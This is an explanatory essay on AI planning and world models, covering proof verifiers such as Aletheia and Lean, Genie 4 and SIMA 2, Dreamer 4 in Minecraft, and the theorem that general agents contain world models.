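Plans in ordinary language are harder to score than chess positions, but a program can sometimes score them. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) tested a method, Mind Evolution, on travel plans and meeting schedules. A language model writes a set of candidate plans, and a program scores them and identifies their faults. The model combines and revises the candidates to make the next generation.

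For the island wedding, one plan might have the right ferry and another an affordable hotel. The evaluator would report that the first is over budget and the second misses the ceremony, and the model could try to combine the good parts. Combining plans is an advantage over "best of N", which picks the best of many separate attempts, and over sequential revision, which keeps repairing a single draft. Mind Evolution significantly outperformed both. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Mind Evolution a success rate of over 98% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model much less capable than those of 2026.

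Unlike AlphaProof's theorems, the planning problems didn't have to be translated into a formal language. But the model still needed a dependable evaluator, and Lee and colleagues name this need as the main limitation. Their evaluation program can check a budget or whether two meetings clash because someone wrote those rules down. It can't account for a traveler who gets seasick unless someone included that too. The success rate therefore measures how often the model satisfies stated constraints, which is only part of planning a trip and an even smaller part of the four-year plans Hassabis has in mind. Lee and colleagues hoped to replace the program with evaluators based on language models.

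### Aletheia and its verifier

DeepMind has since built a system for mathematics that relies on such an evaluator. Meanwhile, in September 2025, a version of Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest and solved a problem that no university team could (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). The version on sale was weaker and reached only bronze level on the 2025 mathematical olympiad in Google's internal tests. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, found that this version showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations.

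The new system, Aletheia, runs on Deep Think and has three parts. A generator writes a proof in ordinary language, a verifier looks for errors and a reviser tries to repair them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as a loop that continues until the system reaches a reliable conclusion. The verifier judges whether a conclusion is reliable, and because it is also a language model, it can be wrong.

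The extra work seems to improve results. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* lists scores on a set of advanced olympiad-style problems: 30 for Gemini 3 Pro, 65.7 for the 2025 gold-medal model, 76.7 for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 91.9 for Aletheia.

Aletheia has also done some original mathematics. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, it solved four open ones autonomously. It also attempted First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that mathematicians had taken from their current research. Lean can check formal proofs automatically, but Aletheia's solutions were in ordinary language, so people had to assess them. A majority of assessors accepted six.

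### The 2026 olympiad

By July 2026 the olympiad was almost too easy for the best systems. Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their models, a result only seven of the 666 students achieved, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

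The weaker entries are more informative about automatic proof checking. A system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models took part officially and scored 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system's two verifiers had put the score at roughly 32. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, the two the system failed to solve, where the verifiers scored the proofs too high.

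*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested how much a model's performance depends on the harness, the software that decides when to call the model and what to show it. Changing the harness raised the open model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 points to 32.0, while Claude Fable 5 completed the contest with either harness. None of the weaker models solved problem 3 in any of 18 runs, whichever harness they used. A good harness helps a model use ideas it can already produce, but it doesn't seem to supply ideas the model never has.

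### How general models play chess

Unlike the 2024 chess model, which covered only games, general models cover nearly every subject, but Hassabis said in December 2025 that they still could not play chess decently. In August 2025, Google's data-science platform Kaggle and DeepMind launched Kaggle Game Arena, where general models play one another. According to Chessdom, the models in the first chess ranking received only text, with no tools and no check that their moves were legal, and each pair played at least 40 matches.

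In early February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models and said that the new models relied on pattern recognition instead of brute-force calculation. Google compared this with how people play, but it could also mean that the models don't look very far ahead.

A model can rank first among language models and still play chess badly. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models over more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models were probably from 2025 or earlier, so the result supports Hassabis's remark at the time he made it but doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 play.

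Schultz and colleagues got excellent chess out of a transformer, so the design is not to blame. The ChessArena researchers also made a small general model much better at chess by training it on the game. General models therefore seem to play badly mostly for lack of practice. That supports Hassabis's suspicion that many of their failures are separate and fixable. But it is less encouraging if every skill needs its own training, since a person who had read as many chess books as these models have would be hard to beat.

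### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive reasoning so far came from another company's model, Anthropic's Claude. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis implies that the error in the best simple estimate of the number of primes below x grows only slightly faster than √x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters had expected a solution around 2035.

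In a statement on alpo.ge, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him, including chaining together constructions called theta lifts. For a sum with X terms, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so the chain grows with the problem. Alpöge says he has little mastery of the field where much of the later argument takes place, so Claude must have done more than fill in details for him.

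This makes it hard to maintain that language models only recombine familiar arguments or lose track of their reasoning after a few pages. It is weaker evidence that they can find their own direction. Anthropic had asked Claude about the hypothesis before, and reported in August that Claude failed to resolve it but found a different new result while trying. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference in the autumn. Newer work by others may have too, since his timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

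Lean's part is easier to identify, because it checked a proof that no referee could have read, either in prose or in Lean. The prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge thought it inappropriate to publish the prose before he had mastered the mathematics, so he released only the Lean proof, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Without Lean's check, the result would have been a remarkable but unverified claim from a model that also makes things up.

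Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled every file, confirmed that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker on it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the proof passed every test. He also explained why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, which no checker can confirm.

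People will take longer to understand the proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it assumed thirteen statements that only the Lean version proves. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

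## Genie: learning how the world responds to actions

A mathematical problem fits on a page, and the page usually contains everything that defines it. Few practical problems are like that. Hassabis's case for world models starts from what people leave off the page. He set it out on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, and it has three premises:

1. Text leaves out a lot about space, motion and touch. Some of this, such as a smell or the angle of a robot's motor, is very hard to put into words.
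2. Robots need this knowledge, and so does an assistant that accompanies someone through the day on a phone or smart glasses.
3. A system that can generate a realistic world must "in a sense" have understood how that world works.

The second premise matters for AGI partly because Hassabis's definition includes physical skill. Someone who prefers Legg's ratings, which exclude physical skill, could accept the first two premises and still expect text to be enough for AGI.

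In June 2026 Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked Hassabis whether text-based models that may soon improve themselves, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could lead to AGI. In the transcript, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), Hassabis replied that his lab bets on several approaches and that a full AGI would also need to understand the physical world. Albergotti said, "I'm going to take that as a no." Hassabis's answer was milder than a no, since a model that had improved itself on text and code might then help build whatever was missing.

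Hassabis also connects world models with scientific creativity. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Imagination is a type of simulation." Einstein imagined riding trains at nearly the speed of light, and Hassabis thinks an AI may need a similar ability to test ideas by imagining them. A month earlier, he said he could imagine a model planning in visuals instead of text, according to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity*.

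### From platform games to Genie 4

Genie is DeepMind's main attempt to build such a simulator. Jake Bruce and colleagues described the first version in February 2024. It learned from about 30,000 hours of internet videos of 2D platform games. The videos showed the screen but not which buttons the players pressed, so Genie had to infer the actions. It had three parts:

1. A tokenizer compressed each frame of video into tokens.
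2. An action model compared each frame with the next and summed up the change as one of only eight codes. During training, another network had to rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and this code.
3. A dynamics model took the tokens so far, plus a code, and predicted the tokens of the next frame.

The method works because there are only eight codes, which carry three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The earlier frames already show that the clouds are drifting left, so training pushes the codes towards what those frames don't show, such as whether the player is about to jump. After training, a person can choose a code by pressing a button, and the dynamics model generates the result. Nobody labels the codes, so players find out what they do by trying them. A code might also capture something other than the player's action, such as an enemy's random movement,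 which is equally hard to predict.

Google DeepMind (2024) followed this with Genie 2, which turned a single image into a 3D world that a person or an AI agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse. Its worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) extended this to a few minutes, at 720p and 24 frames per second. Genie 3 is autoregressive, like a language model, but it generates frames instead of words, with about 42 milliseconds for each frame. If the player returns to a place after a minute, the relevant details are about 1,440 frames back.

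In one example, the trees beside a building stayed the same after going out of view, even though nobody had given Genie 3 an explicit 3D map. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also listed its weaknesses. Agents could perform only a limited range of actions, and the model had difficulty simulating interactions between several agents. It could not reproduce real places exactly, and text was often illegible unless the user's description included it.

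Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced a successor to Genie 3 on 27 October 2026, with sound and more natural human motion. It opened to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). The new worlds look more realistic but do not last as long as the "few minutes" of Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of about a minute of continuous interaction, while the headline of ifanr's *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026) gives 120 seconds.

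Genie 4 also relies on language models for planning. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the frames, plans the next steps and checks whether they happened. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. For now, Genie and Gemini are separate models that exchange text and pictures.

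### An agent inside a generated world

DeepMind also wants to train agents in Genie's worlds. Its agent SIMA 2, from November 2025, is built on Gemini and plays video games by looking at the screen and sending keyboard and mouse commands. The first SIMA completed 31% of complex tasks, SIMA 2 completed roughly twice that share, and people completed 71%.

When the two systems work together, Genie generates a world and SIMA 2 receives a goal, such as walking to a particular building. SIMA 2 chooses an action, Genie generates the resulting frames, and SIMA 2 chooses again. Genie has no information about the goal. A Gemini model can set the tasks and score the attempts, and SIMA 2 can learn from the scores. Hassabis described this as "one AI playing in the mind of another AI", according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025). He hopes the loop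 could eventually set and solve millions of increasingly difficult tasks without human designers.

AlphaProof learned from a similar loop, but Lean rejected its mistakes, and SIMA 2 has no such check. If Genie lets a cup pass through a table, SIMA 2 may learn that cups do this, and the Gemini model that scores the attempt may not catch the error. The published success rates come from ordinary games with programmed rules, so they do not show whether skills an agent learns inside Genie work elsewhere.

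### Does generating a world show understanding?

Hassabis called it "kind of mindblowing" how well Google's video generator Veo 3 modelled intuitive physics, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis says world models are making progress*. By December 2025 he was more careful, saying that the physics in video models was only approximate. It looked realistic to a casual viewer, he said, but was not accurate enough to rely on for robotics.

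A small error can matter a great deal to a robot. Suppose a model makes objects fall with 10% too little acceleration. A cup dropped from one metre should land after 0.45 seconds, but in the model it takes 0.48. At 24 frames per second, the difference is just over half a frame, which hardly anyone would notice. But when the real cup hits the floor, the model's cup is still 10 centimetres above it, so a robot that had learned to catch in the model would close its hand in the wrong place.

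Hassabis described a benchmark that would measure such errors. Game engines calculate physics from explicit equations, so DeepMind was using them to create simple experiments with known correct answers, such as balls rolling down tracks. It wanted to find out whether a model had learned Newton's laws exactly. DeepMind does not appear to have published any results, and Popular AI points out that Genie 4 launched without a reproducible physics benchmark.

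The best available evidence comes from a similar test of older models. In January 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues, including several DeepMind researchers, filmed real physical events, gave video models the opening of each film and compared their continuations with what had happened. They found that the models' physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Current models are probably much better at physics, but this finding is evidence against Hassabis's third premise, which treats realism as a sign of understanding.

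Genie 4 also makes mistakes unrelated to equations. Popular AI reported that viewers of DeepMind's own demonstrations saw a castle tower change from square to round and a motorcyclist gain a helmet, although the prompt had specified that he wore none. These are only a few cases that viewers happened to spot. DeepMind warns that objects can change or drift over time, especially in longer sessions. A game engine avoids this problem because it stores every object and its position, including objects that are out of view.

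The third premise therefore seems true only in a weak form. A model could not generate a convincing river without learning something about how water moves, but how much it has learned has to be measured. The most informative tests involve actions that are rare in the training videos, because a model can get a common event right by reproducing what it has seen many times. Predicting what happens when someone pushes a familiar object from an unusual angle is harder.

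### Dreamer 4

An imperfect world model can still be useful for training. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap showed this in September 2025 with Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make tools from them. The hardest goal in the test was to find a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player needs wood to make the first tools, then stone, then iron for a pickaxe that can mine diamonds.

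Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from recordings of people playing. It then trained inside that model by reinforcement learning, without playing the real game until the final test. It found a diamond in 0.7% of attempts, and the researchers presented it as the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. It made the iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts.

These figures support the case for world models but also show how far they had to go. Dreamer 4 did better than an agent the researchers had built on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, so practising in a learned world helped. But even after making the pickaxe, it found a diamond only about once in 40 attempts (0.7 / 29 ≈ 0.024). This last stage involves a long search underground, during which mistakes can accumulate. Minecraft is also much easier to learn than a kitchen, because it is made of blocks and always follows the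 same rules.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Dreamer 4 shows that a world model can help an agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot do without one. The paper was earlier titled *General agents need world models*.

The result depends on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have applied the term to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. Hassabis uses it for a model that understands cause and effect in the physical world. Genie's world model predicts pictures, and Dreamer 4's predicts compressed video frames and rewards. Richens and colleagues use the term for a model that estimates, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state, whether or not those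 states involve pictures or physics.

The theorem assumes a simple environment. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. It can also pursue goals made up of as many as n smaller goals in sequence, and for each of these it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Someone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every probability, with an error of at most

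|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Roughly quadrupling n halves this limit. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that the noon ferry reaches the island with probability 0.7 and otherwise turns back. An agent on the quay must take the ferry ten times, returning to the quay after each trip. If it begins by turning left, it succeeds by reaching the island at most r times. If it begins by turning right, it succeeds by reaching the island more than r times. It cannot control the weather, so its best strategy is to choose the likelier outcome:

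| r | At most r arrivals | More than r arrivals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left at r = 7. It would do so only if the ferry's probability of arriving were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so an observer can infer that the probability lies in that range. With 100 trips, the agent would switch at r = 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. A weaker agent's choices are less informative, because an agent that only had to succeed half as often as the best one (δ = 0.5) could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The observer can repeat the procedure for other states and actions until the model is complete.

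Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, these agents failed some goals completely, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

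The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such agents need not learn these probabilities at all. The theorem also allows an agent to be wrong about rare events. If the ferry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down, the formula with n = 101 and δ = 0.2 allows an error of about 0.005, five times the true probability. The agent could therefore succeed at most of its goals while badly misjudging the chance of the breakdowns that matter most for safety.

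### What this means for language models

The theorem supports Hassabis's view that long-term planning depends on a world model. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long tasks must learn how its environment works. They see this as a reason to build explicit world models, which researchers can inspect and use for planning.

But the theorem applies regardless of how the world model was acquired, so it covers language models too. If an LLM can pursue many-step goals well across some environment, it must already contain a world model of that environment, even if it learned only from text. Getting a world model would then not require joining the LLM to Genie or replacing it with the kind of system LeCun wants. The claim that LLMs lack world models therefore depends on evidence that they fail at long tasks, and it becomes weaker as they improve.

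What an LLM has learned about one environment may not carry over to another. An LLM that can repair a large program must have learned a good deal about how software responds to changes, but it might still be unable to predict how a pram behaves on a wet gangway. Hassabis's first premise could therefore be right about physical tasks even if LLMs have excellent models of text environments.

Researchers can also train language models to be world models directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a text environment will respond to an agent's actions. The researchers tried it as a separate simulator and also tried combining prediction and decision-making in one model. They argue that work on LLM agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions and neglected predicting their results.

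The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent can have a good world model and still plan badly, so better predictions from Genie would not by themselves make SIMA 2 or Gemini good at four-year plans.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks in the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Because parts of the world are too complex or unpredictable to model in advance, they argue, an agent will have to keep learning as it acts there. It can learn this way only as fast as the world responds to its actions. This kind of continual learning is on Hassabis's list of what current systems lack.
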